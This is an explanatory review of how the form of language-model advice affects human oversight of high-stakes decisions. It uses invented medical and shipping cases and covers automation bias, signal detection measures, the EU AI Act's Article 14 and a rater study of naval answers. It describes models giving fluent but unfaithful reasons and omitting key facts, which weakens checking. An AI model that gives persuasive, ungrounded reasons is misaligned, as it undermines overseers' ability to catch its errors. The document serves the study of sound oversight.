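# How the presentation of language-model advice affects human oversight of high-stakes decisions

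## What oversight means and how it is measured

Language-enabled decision support is software that uses a language model to summarise a situation, recommend an action or explain a recommendation for the person making a decision. That person may be a doctor, a ship's officer, an expert reviewer or a member of a military staff, and remains responsible for the outcome. Human oversight is the checking this person does before acting on the advice. Its quality depends on how reliably the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice in the time available.

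In one imagined case, a system in an emergency department reads a patient's notes and laboratory results, then writes a five-line summary for the doctor on duty, who must decide what to prescribe. It recommends amoxicillin for a chest infection but omits an old clinic letter in the same record that mentions a severe reaction to penicillin, the family of drugs to which amoxicillin belongs. In another imagined case, a system on a cargo ship at night combines radar and position reports and advises the officer of the watch to hold course because the vessel approaching from the port side has to give way. The officer could tell from the vessel's lights that it is a trawler with its nets out, and the collision rules require a cargo ship to keep clear of a trawler at work. In both cases the advice is well written but wrong, and the person receiving it has access to the evidence against it.

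In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the human operator with whatever the designers could not automate, plus the tiring task of monitoring the machine. Because the operator gets less practice at the routine work, they handle rare, hard cases with weaker skills and need more training than before. A doctor who checks a language model's summaries instead of reading the records is in a similar position.

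### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help its user in a situation of uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice, which an observer can record. Either can occur without the other. A doctor with too many patients to read each record may distrust an AI summary and use it anyway. An officer may rate a system highly on a questionnaire because it usually agrees with them, but that rating is little evidence of whether they would notice its mistakes.

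Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe outcomes, not their causes. One possible cause of overreliance is automation bias, a tendency to favour automated advice over available contrary information. If a model recommends amoxicillin for an unconscious patient whose past reaction to penicillin appears nowhere in the record, a doctor who follows the advice has nothing to weigh against it, so automation bias does not explain the error. If a clinic letter describing the reaction is one click away, automation bias is a plausible explanation, but the doctor may also have read the letter and misjudged it. An experiment meant to demonstrate automation bias therefore has to give participants access to the contrary information, and preferably compare people who see it alongside advice with people who see it alone.

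Research on cockpit automation distinguishes errors of commission, such as a pilot following a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a failing engine because no alarm sounded. A summary that leaves out a patient's allergy can lead a doctor to make an error of omission, because every sentence in it may be true, leaving the doctor no false claim to reject.

Some decision support forms part of a human-autonomy team, in which people and at least one partly autonomous system work interdependently towards a shared goal. The doctor's system is closer to a tool, because nobody receives amoxicillin if the doctor does nothing. But if the cargo ship steers itself and the officer supervises, the ship keeps its course while the officer reads the advice, and an officer who does nothing accepts that course. A paragraph that is harmless in the emergency department can therefore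 be dangerous on the bridge because of the time it takes to read.

### What the person sees

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, treats transparency as a broader idea than explanation, though people often use the words as synonyms. It defines transparency as how well a person can understand and predict the system, and divides it into two components. Display transparency is a real-time picture of what the system is doing, which researchers grade by levels, from current state up to predictions and uncertainty. Explainability concerns the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation, given after the fact. On the bridge, a screen that labels the approaching vessel "cargo ship" provides display transparency, and it would let the officer spot the misclassification at a glance. A sentence about who must give way is an explanation, and in this case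 its reasoning is sound but rests on the false premise that the vessel is a cargo ship.

The committee expected people under time pressure to rely on the display, and expected explanations mainly to help them understand the system better for later occasions. It also cited studies in which explanations increased trust, at the risk of overreliance, even when they gave the reader no meaningful new information.

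Advice can take many forms, and the form can vary while the recommendation stays the same. The doctor's system could present amoxicillin in any of these ways:

| Form of advice | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Start amoxicillin", with no reason |
| Narrative explanation | The recommendation and a paragraph of ordinary prose about the fever, the cough and the X-ray |
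| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text that the model produced before its answer |
| Two-sided explanation | Arguments for amoxicillin and arguments against it |
| Confidence statement | "85% confident" |
| Grounding | The laboratory result, clinic letter or assumption on which each claim rests |

A designer can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept the advice, for instance by asking the doctor to enter a choice of drug first.

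None of these forms guarantees that the stated reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. A model might produce "amoxicillin" because the word often follows similar notes in its training text, then produce a paragraph about the X-ray that is medically correct but unfaithful. A faithful reason can also accompany a bad recommendation, and a doctor would probably find that reason more useful because the flaw would be visible.

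### The four outcomes

If advice is simply right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

The acceptance rate of wrong advice is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and it measures overreliance. The acceptance rate of right advice is the same share for right recommendations. Underreliance is the remaining share of right recommendations, which people don't accept. Final accuracy is the share of all decisions that turn out correct, whether the advice was right or wrong.

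Researchers report some of these figures more often than others. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the system overall, which cannot distinguish good oversight from bad because it combines the two rows of the table. Raees and Papangelis selected experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form, so the wider literature is likely to report these figures less completely.

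The table also doesn't separate influence from coincidence. A doctor who had already settled on amoxicillin and then reads "amoxicillin" counts as accepting the advice, though the advice changed nothing. Many experimenters therefore record a decision before showing the advice and another afterward, so they can look only at cases where the person and the system first disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong switches to the system's answer when that answer is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right keeps their answer when the system's answer is wrong.

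These measures can show that people rely too little on AI advice, the opposite of automation bias. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists looking for lesions in the colon. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. People mostly kept their first answer, and because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, this caused more errors than it prevented. The advice in this comparison was either a choice, sometimes with a confidence level, or a probability. The comparison did not test whether people resist a page of persuasive prose as firmly.

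The two-step procedure could also easily understate overreliance in practice, because asking for a first answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Twenty of the 22 reviewed experiments used such a procedure, but a doctor in a real department may well see the recommendation before forming any view.

Language-model advice also fits poorly with the assumption that advice is either right or wrong. A summary with a recommendation may contain fifteen claims, and a doctor may accept the diagnosis, change the recommended drug and miss a wrong date. An experimenter has to score the claims one by one or decide in advance which error counts. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed these metrics mostly on classification tasks with fixed answers and have barely tested them on generative systems.

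### Discrimination and readiness to accept

People can accept wrong advice less often without getting better at spotting it, by rejecting more advice overall. Signal detection theory separates this general tendency to accept or reject advice from discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Suppose that each recommendation leaves the doctor with an impression of how sound it is, and that one could place these impressions on a scale. Right advice tends to land higher than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The basic model represents them as two bell curves of equal width. The doctor has a cut-off somewhere on the scale and accepts whatever falls above it. H, the hit rate, is the share of right advice above the cut-off. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of wrong advice above it. These are the same two acceptance rates as before. The function z converts a share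 into a distance in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Two formulas follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes it as the distance, in standard deviations, between the means of the two curves, with 0 for someone who cannot distinguish them. The second quantity, c, is the criterion, the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting.

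The formulas fail when someone accepts all or none of the advice of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) used in a study of hazardous and safe images, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. This correction matters in small studies. A doctor who accepts all of 5 wrong recommendations gets an F of 0.90, while one who accepts all of 20 gets 0.975. If their hit rates are equal, their values of d′ differ by almost 0.7, even though both accepted every wrong recommendation.

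Discrimination also differs from calibration, which is how closely stated or felt confidence matches actual accuracy. A system that labels every recommendation "80% confident" and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but the label doesn't help a doctor identify the 20% that are wrong.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One group of people sees them in display A, and a comparable group sees them in display B. Each case has two options, one right and one wrong, so a person who rejects the advice decides correctly exactly when the advice is wrong.

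| Invented figures | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people accept (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice that people accept (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| H | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| d′ | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| c | −0.39 | −1.24 |

Under display A people get 68 decisions right by accepting and 12 by rejecting. Under display B the figures are 76 and 4. Accuracy is 80% either way, and a trial that reported nothing else would call the displays equivalent. Yet people using display B catch a third as many errors. (Someone who accepted everything without reading it would also score 80%.)

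Display B has two effects on accuracy that cancel out. It makes people more willing to accept advice, which raises accuracy here because four-fifths of the advice is right, but it also makes them worse at telling right advice from wrong, which lowers accuracy. If display B had changed only their willingness to accept, leaving d′ at 1.29, they would have accepted about 78 of the right recommendations and between 14 and 15 of the wrong ones, and about 83 decisions would have been correct.

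The tie also depends on the system being right exactly 80% of the time. If accuracy fell to 50% at a new hospital or on an unfamiliar stretch of coast, and people kept accepting right and wrong recommendations at the same rates, display A would yield between 72 and 73 correct decisions per hundred and display B between 57 and 58. At 95% accuracy, display B would do better, with about 91 correct decisions to display A's 84, but accepting every recommendation would yield 95. The case for having a person check at all would then depend on how much harm the remaining errors do. Final accuracy doesn't measure this, because it counts a needless delay and a fatal prescription equally. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times the damage of rejecting a right one, the original figures at 80% accuracy give 92 units of harm per hundred decisions under display A and 164 under display B.

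Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice-taking with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. Averaged over ten real datasets, the procedure raised accuracy by 4.45 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by almost 12 points in the cases where the AI was wrong. They still recommend it, which is reasonable given how often the AI was right, but a hospital that wanted above all to catch the AI's errors might choose differently on the same evidence.

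In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether advice changes the decision criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they say that something is present. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked without help. Three groups saw advice prepared with GPT-4 and fixed at 70% accuracy: a bare recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues, or a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. However, the criterion was lower than in the unaided group by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.21 respectively in the three groups that saw a recommendation, so they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The exploration group's criterion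 did not differ significantly from the unaided group's, but its members took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given a bare recommendation.

The result supports measuring c, though it is weaker evidence about oversight than the title suggests. In this experiment a "hit" means finding a theme that is present, whereas in the invented example it means accepting correct advice, so the two values of c describe different thresholds. The unaided participants were also very cautious, with a c of about 1.16, so a drop of 0.34 still leaves a person cautious. Whether that drop is harmful depends on how serious a false alarm is. Benk and Miller also claim that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they base this on differences in task knowledge among lay participants.

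### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the systems that it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets people oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, so as to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that deploys it. Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

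- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the article calls automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

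Point (b) singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which includes both the doctor's system and the officer's. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. But the duty concerns awareness, and a person can know about automation bias and still show it. Article 14 does not mention underreliance or set a rate at which overseers must catch errors. Displays A and B could both leave their users informed, trained and free to override, and the wording of paragraph 4 would not obviously distinguish them. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

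These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed the high-risk rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I. *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, an article from the digital-policy project CADE, lists medical devices among the Annex I products and gives August 2026 as the original date for Annex III. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the rules only if its design later changes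 significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

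## Why the form of advice should affect checking

Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee, but it doesn't specify what a screen should show to make them look for errors. Four theories are relevant to that choice, covering trust, awareness of what a system is doing, the persuasive effect of fluent writing, and the effort of checking. All four imply that the form of a recommendation affects how people scrutinise it, but they differ on which forms help, most of all on whether a well-written paragraph of reasons does.

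### Matching trust to capability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that when automation is too complex for people to understand completely, they use trust to decide whether to rely on it. That trust can be higher or lower than the automation's capability justifies. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted the automated navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and undermined their benefits by rejecting them.

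Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and capability, which is a broader sense than the match between confidence and accuracy. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Suppose the doctor's system summarises laboratory results very well but often misses allergies in scanned letters. A doctor who gives the whole system one average level of trust will trust it too much on allergies and too little on laboratory results. A language model makes this mistake easy because it can write about both in the same even tone.

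Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They say a display should show how the system has performed and how its performance depends on the situation, along with intermediate results in a form operators can understand. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can judge it more accurately. In one experiment they cite, the brightness of each information source indicated its reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. In another, pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention appropriately between the tool and the raw data.

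The theory predicts that a display showing where a system is strong and weak will make people accept more correct advice and less wrong advice, which raises d′. A blanket warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't give them this information, so it should only make them more cautious. That shifts the criterion c, and they reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

People also learn from the faults they see. In studies of operators running a simulated plant, a fault reduced trust most right away, and the effect then faded. A time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in reliance. But a doctor may never find out that a summary omitted an allergy, particularly if the patient reacts after moving to another ward. Experience can't correct the doctor's trust in that case, so they have to learn about such omissions from the display or from training.

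### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, asked what an operator needs to see to supervise a partly independent machine such as an unmanned vehicle. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person in a changing environment perceives its elements, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these steps into three levels of information about the machine. The right-hand column applies the levels to the cargo ship, with invented figures.

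| Level | What the display shows | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | "Vessel to port: cargo ship. Plan: hold course." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | "The vessel to port has to give way." |
| 3 | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty | "If neither ship turns, they pass within 100 metres in 9 minutes. Vessel type uncertain." |

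The vessel is really a trawler, so the officer can catch the mistake from the label at level 1 but not from the rule at level 2. Level 3 shows how much depends on the other ship turning, which gives the officer a reason to look at it again.

The levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. They also expect extra information to increase workload, though the system can offset some of this by calculating the projections itself. They don't expect transparency in itself to increase trust, since a clear view of an unreliable system should reduce it. They predict that operators will more often use accurate advice and reject inaccurate advice. Researchers have tested this prediction in simulated missions by adding the levels one at a time.

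Level 2 includes both display transparency and explanation, which the National Academies committee treats as distinct. The words "has to give way" beside a symbol on the radar screen are part of the real-time display, while a paragraph justifying the plan is an explanation. The committee thinks people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. They can use them during a lull before a decision, or in a review afterwards.

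An explanation is therefore unusable when it takes too long for the time available. A 150-word paragraph takes about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, before any checking. An officer with nine minutes and one approaching vessel has time for that, but an officer with six vessels on the screen or 30 seconds to act does not. Competing tasks can create time pressure even without a tight deadline. A doctor may have ten minutes for a patient and still have no time to read if other patients are waiting. If the committee is right, the benefit of adding a written explanation to a status display should shrink as decision time gets shorter.

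The committee reported that researchers disagree about whether even a status display helps under such pressure. Some want more real-time information because systems that keep learning will change faster than their users' understanding of them. Others think that people in demanding military situations are too overloaded to evaluate a machine, so they need the information in training, briefings or debriefings. The committee called for experiments on this.

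It also described how early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, explained their output by printing the chain of rules they had applied. These traces helped people understand the systems, but critics compared them to soliloquies because they were long and contained more than the reader wanted to know. A language model's reasoning trace can have the same fault.

### Fluency and persuasion

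According to the third theory, readers treat fluency (the ease with which they take in a statement), coherence and a confident tone as signs that the statement is true. This shortcut is often reasonable with people, since a colleague who gives an orderly account of a case has usually understood it. It is much less reliable with a language model, which can write an orderly account whether or not its recommendation is right.

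Lee and See's account of trust suggests how the form of advice could affect checking. People form trust partly by analysis, partly by analogy with familiar categories and partly by feeling, and Lee and See conclude that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. The National Academies report gives an example of trust by analogy, in which someone who talks like a pilot may receive the trust due to a pilot, whatever the content of the explanation. Similarly, readers could give a paragraph some of the trust they would give a clinician because it uses the vocabulary and format of a clinical note.

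Many of the studies that Lee and See reviewed found that features of presentation with no obvious link to capability affected trust. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. People relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Some evidence also suggests that people comply with messages phrased as commands when they might not comply with the same content phrased as information.

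None of these studies tested machine-written reasons, so they support the theory only by analogy. The theory predicts that if an experimenter improves only the wording and keeps the recommendation and evidence constant, people will accept more correct advice and more incorrect advice. The criterion would fall, and d′ would stay the same or decrease. Experiments with lay readers have since measured the effects of persuasive wording directly.

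This conflicts with the case for level 2 information, because a paragraph of reasons is both an account of the system's reasoning and persuasive text. Comparing advice with and without the paragraph can't separate the two effects. An experimenter would also need to test a fluent paragraph that adds no information, and a bare list of the original paragraph's evidence.

### The cost of checking

Many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, perhaps without noticing. In many earlier experiments, the explanation saved no effort. In a reading-comprehension task, for instance, reading the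 AI's explanation took about as much work as reading the passage and answering unaided.

They tested the idea with mazes. Online workers had to say which of four exits was the real one, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The AI's explanation was a route through the maze to the exit it suggested. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

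| What varied | Participants | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Route highlighted on the maze, or no explanation | 340 | Lower with the highlight on hard mazes; no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
| Route written out as a list of turns, or highlighted | 340, half of them from the first comparison | Higher with the written list on medium and hard mazes |
| Highlight that turned blue after crossing a wall | 15 with this display | 0% on hard mazes |
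| Bonus of $0.50 or $0.01 for each correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus on hard mazes |

The comparison between the written list and the highlight is the most relevant to language models. Both described the same route, but readers had to match the written turns to the maze one by one. In an exploratory analysis, people did no better with the written list than with no explanation. They also did no worse, which is weak evidence against the idea that any explanation increases trust just by being present. The result does not refute the fluency theory, because a list of lefts and rights has none of the persuasive qualities of good prose.

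Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted that highlighting would help on medium mazes. The estimate was in the predicted direction, but the uncertainty interval included zero. After seeing the result, they suggested that the medium mazes were too easy. This is plausible, but it shows that the theory doesn't predict how hard a task has to be for highlighting to help. The 0% figure comes from an exploratory test with very few people. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes a fifth experiment, in which workers could give up some pay for the AI's help. They valued the help more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was simpler.

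Mazes suit this theory unusually well, because all the evidence is on the screen and an error is beyond dispute once seen. Nothing in the doctor's paragraph about fever, cough and X-ray exposes an error as clearly as a wall does in a maze. Fok and Weld (2023) concluded more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. An account of the system's reasoning that doesn't help with verification should not be expected to improve decisions. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever method produces the explanation.

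Some claims in a summary can also be easy to check and others hard. If the system writes that the patient reacted badly to penicillin in 2019, a link to the clinic letter lets the doctor confirm it in seconds. If it writes "no known allergies", no single document proves the claim, so the doctor has to search the whole record. Links to sources should therefore help much more with false statements than with omissions, unless the display also shows which documents the system searched.

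Fok and Weld also distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the advice was sensible given what the person could know. A doctor who follows wrong advice because they could not check it fails on outcome but may pass on strategy. On this view, any explanation can improve outcomes only to a limited extent when the task is hard to verify.

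The theory of checking costs predicts that a new form of advice will reduce overreliance if it makes errors easier to find, but will do little if it only adds more to read. Higher stakes for the person checking should also reduce overreliance.

### A simple rule

The following rule is an illustration of how these influences combine. A person checks a recommendation when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance the person gives to the advice being wrong, d is the chance that checking would find the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and C is the time or money that checking takes. L and C must be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of work. All the figures are invented.

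| Situation | p | d | L | C | p × d × L | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 0.10 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Confident narrative | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Confident narrative with the evidence beside each claim | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Bare recommendation under time pressure | 0.10 | 0.8 | 100 | 9 | 8 | No |
| Narrative that directs attention away from the error | 0.10 | 0.4 | 100 | 5 | 4 | No |

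The confident narrative halves p, so the person stops checking. Whether that is a mistake depends on the true error rate, which the person doesn't know. If the advice is still wrong 10% of the time, checking a hundred recommendations would cost 500 and prevent losses of 800, so the narrative has made the person worse off by 300. If the narrative comes from a better system that is wrong only 5% of the time, the same checks would prevent losses of 400, so the person is right to stop.

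Placing the evidence beside the claim changes C but not p, so it restores checking without making the reader more suspicious. This is useful in a display because a designer may have little control over how convincing a model's prose is. The last row shows a different danger, in which a narrative may leave the reader's doubts intact but lead them through the same three facts that misled the system, so they check and find no error.

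The rule is a simplification. People rarely calculate like this, and checking can be more or less thorough. A check can also lead someone to reject good advice. And L is the loss felt by the person checking, which may be much smaller than the loss to the patient.

### Why reliable systems are harder to watch

With d, L and C at their starting values, checking is worthwhile only if p is above 6.25%. Suppose that a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users know it. They check every recommendation and catch 8 of the 10 errors in every hundred, so 2 reach patients. The developer then halves the error rate to 5%. Once users notice, they stop checking because it is no longer worthwhile, and all 5 errors reach patients, more than twice as many as before the improvement.

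Doctors are still better off, because their total cost per hundred recommendations falls from 700 (500 for checking and 200 for missed errors) to 500. But if each missed error costs 1,000 in total and doctors bear only 100 of that, the full cost rises from 2,500 to 5,000.

Real operators miss more failures in roughly these conditions. In studies that Lee and See reviewed, people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures. They missed more when the automation was highly reliable and they had other tasks as well. Researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Lee and See offer two explanations. Trust and inattention may reinforce each other, because people who trust a system monitor it less and so see fewer of its faults. Or the operators may be sensibly weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure,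 much as in the rule.

How much incentives can increase checking depends on which of these explanations is correct. If people skip checks because the expected benefit is too small, a larger stake (L) should lead them to check again. But the stake has to grow as errors become rarer. With d at 0.8 and C at 5, L must exceed 125 when the error rate is 5% and 625 when it is 1%.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, makes the stronger claim that employers must pay sharply more for consistent oversight as AI becomes more reliable. The illustrative rule doesn't imply this by itself, since larger bonuses for caught errors would also be paid less often. But when the AI is rarely wrong, even a careful checker approves nearly everything, so an employer may find it hard to tell that person from someone who approves everything. According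 to the summary, an organisation may rationally respond by delaying the better system, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

The experimental support for incentives is narrower. The $0.50 bonus reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong on at least one maze in five, which is weak evidence about errors that occur once in a thousand cases. Helena Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that financial bonuses might not work in the real world and that other benefits, such as making a task more engaging, could replace them. The bonus also rewarded correct answers, which participants could verify by checking the maze carefully. A hospital that penalised only missed errors could push its doctors into rejecting sound advice, which would lower overreliance by shifting their criterion for accepting advice.

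Money may not solve a problem of attention, because a person can want to catch a rare error and still miss it. One experiment in Lee and See's review suggests that more than motivation is involved. Participants in a flight simulation took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes, and afterwards detected substantially more automation failures than participants whose monitoring stayed automated. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators need practice at the work they supervise.

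Another option is to make errors more predictable. Wharton recommends systems that are reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, so that people know where to look. In the invented example, suppose all 5 errors fall among 20 patients whose records contain scanned letters, and the doctor knows this. The chance of error is then 25% for those patients, and p × d × L is 20, well above the cost of checking. The doctor checks 20 records instead of 100 and catches 4 of the 5 errors. Lee and See's specificity is useful in practice because it makes checking worthwhile again, even though the average error rate is still 5%.

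### What theory alone cannot settle

A paragraph of reasons can make checking easier by pointing to the relevant evidence, which lowers C, but it can also make the reader less suspicious, which lowers p. Small differences in the size of these changes can determine whether the person checks. Suppose the paragraph cuts C from 5 to 4. If p falls from 0.10 to 0.07, the person still checks, because the expected benefit of checking is 5.6, which is more than 4. If p falls to 0.04, the expected benefit is only 3.2, so the person stops checking. The theories described here don't give values for these changes, which probably differ between a junior doctor and a consultant.

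The National Academies committee asked when an explanation is worth the time and attention it takes, and whether people should receive transparency information continuously, in sequence or on demand. These questions are still open. The theories suggest what to measure, but only experiments can provide the answers.

The theories also concern readers, but readers can catch an error only if something on the screen or in other material they can consult reveals it. In the maze experiments, the researchers drew every wrong route through a wall, so the errors were always visible. A language model's summary of a patient's record may contain no comparable sign of its mistakes.

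## Inspecting the outputs: what fluent answers leave out

Before anyone uses a language model's answers to make a decision, researchers can check whether the text would help a reader notice a mistake. They can rate how clearly an answer states its basis, or change the input to test whether the stated reasons actually led to the answer.

### Project Comprehension

A group at Howard University, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, took the rating approach in a study called Project Comprehension. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, presented at a 2026 symposium, Nias, Aryal and colleagues call their method forensic because they examine each answer afterwards as evidence of how the system behaves, rather than marking it right or wrong. Their prompts described situations at sea in which the model had to use standard procedures to decide whether an approaching object was a ship, whether to engage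 or withdraw on meeting a friendly vessel, and whether to fight a hostile one or retreat.

This produced 240 prompt-response pairs. Three to five people rated each pair on six scales from 1 to 5, judging how a decision-maker would probably interpret the answer. The last two columns show how closely the raters agreed.

| Scale | What the rater judged | Alpha | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | How clearly the answer communicates doubt or limits | 0.039 | 0.602 |
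| Perceived plausibility | How believable and coherent it seems | 0.223 | 0.502 |
| Comprehension support | How well it explains its reasoning or context | 0.104 | 0.000 |
| Grounding transparency | How clearly it shows sources, assumptions or the basis for its claims | 0.132 | 0.116 |
| Actionability | How well it supports a concrete decision | 0.233 | 0.756 |
| Follow-up worthiness | How far it invites or justifies further questions | 0.188 | 0.225 |

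Raters gave the answers mean scores between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility, comprehension support, actionability and follow-up worthiness, but about 2.4 for grounding transparency and 2.2 for uncertainty. On average, they found the answers believable and usable but saw few clear signs of what the answers were based on.

Nias and colleagues then averaged plausibility, comprehension support and actionability into a score for surface quality and compared it with grounding. The rank correlation was 0.54, so better-looking answers tended to show more of their basis, but 14.6% of the items, or about 35 answers, had high surface quality and low grounding. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a poster abstract on the same project, Watson, Yankey and colleagues (2026) call surface quality "only weakly predictive" of grounding, which understates a correlation that the main paper describes as moderate.

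The 14.6% figure may add little to the correlation, though it sounds like the discovery of a distinct group of deceptive answers. Nias and colleagues don't state their cutoffs between high and low. If they split both scores at the median, about 16% of items would fall in that group from a rank correlation of 0.54 alone, assuming a bell-curve relationship between the scores.

### Can the ratings bear the weight?

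Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha for the six scales ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, below the minimum of 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended even for tentative conclusions.

Kappa is a similar measure for two raters at a time, here averaged over pairs who shared at least five items. It was much higher for some scales. The uncertainty scale has the lowest alpha of the six but the second-highest kappa, so Nias and colleagues are wrong to say that kappa mirrors alpha. Alpha is probably the safer guide, because five shared items are very few.

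Nias and colleagues interpret the low agreement as "genuine interpretive ambiguity" in the answers. Raters agreed more on visible features, such as whether an answer proposed a clear action, than on features they had to infer, such as its assumptions. On this reading, if reviewers understand an answer differently, officers would too, so disagreement among reviewers is a warning about the answer.

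Another possible explanation is that the rating scales are unreliable. Each scale is a single question, and some questions combine two judgements. To get the top score for uncertainty, an answer must communicate it "clearly and appropriately", but a rater can't judge what is appropriate without knowing how uncertain the situation was.

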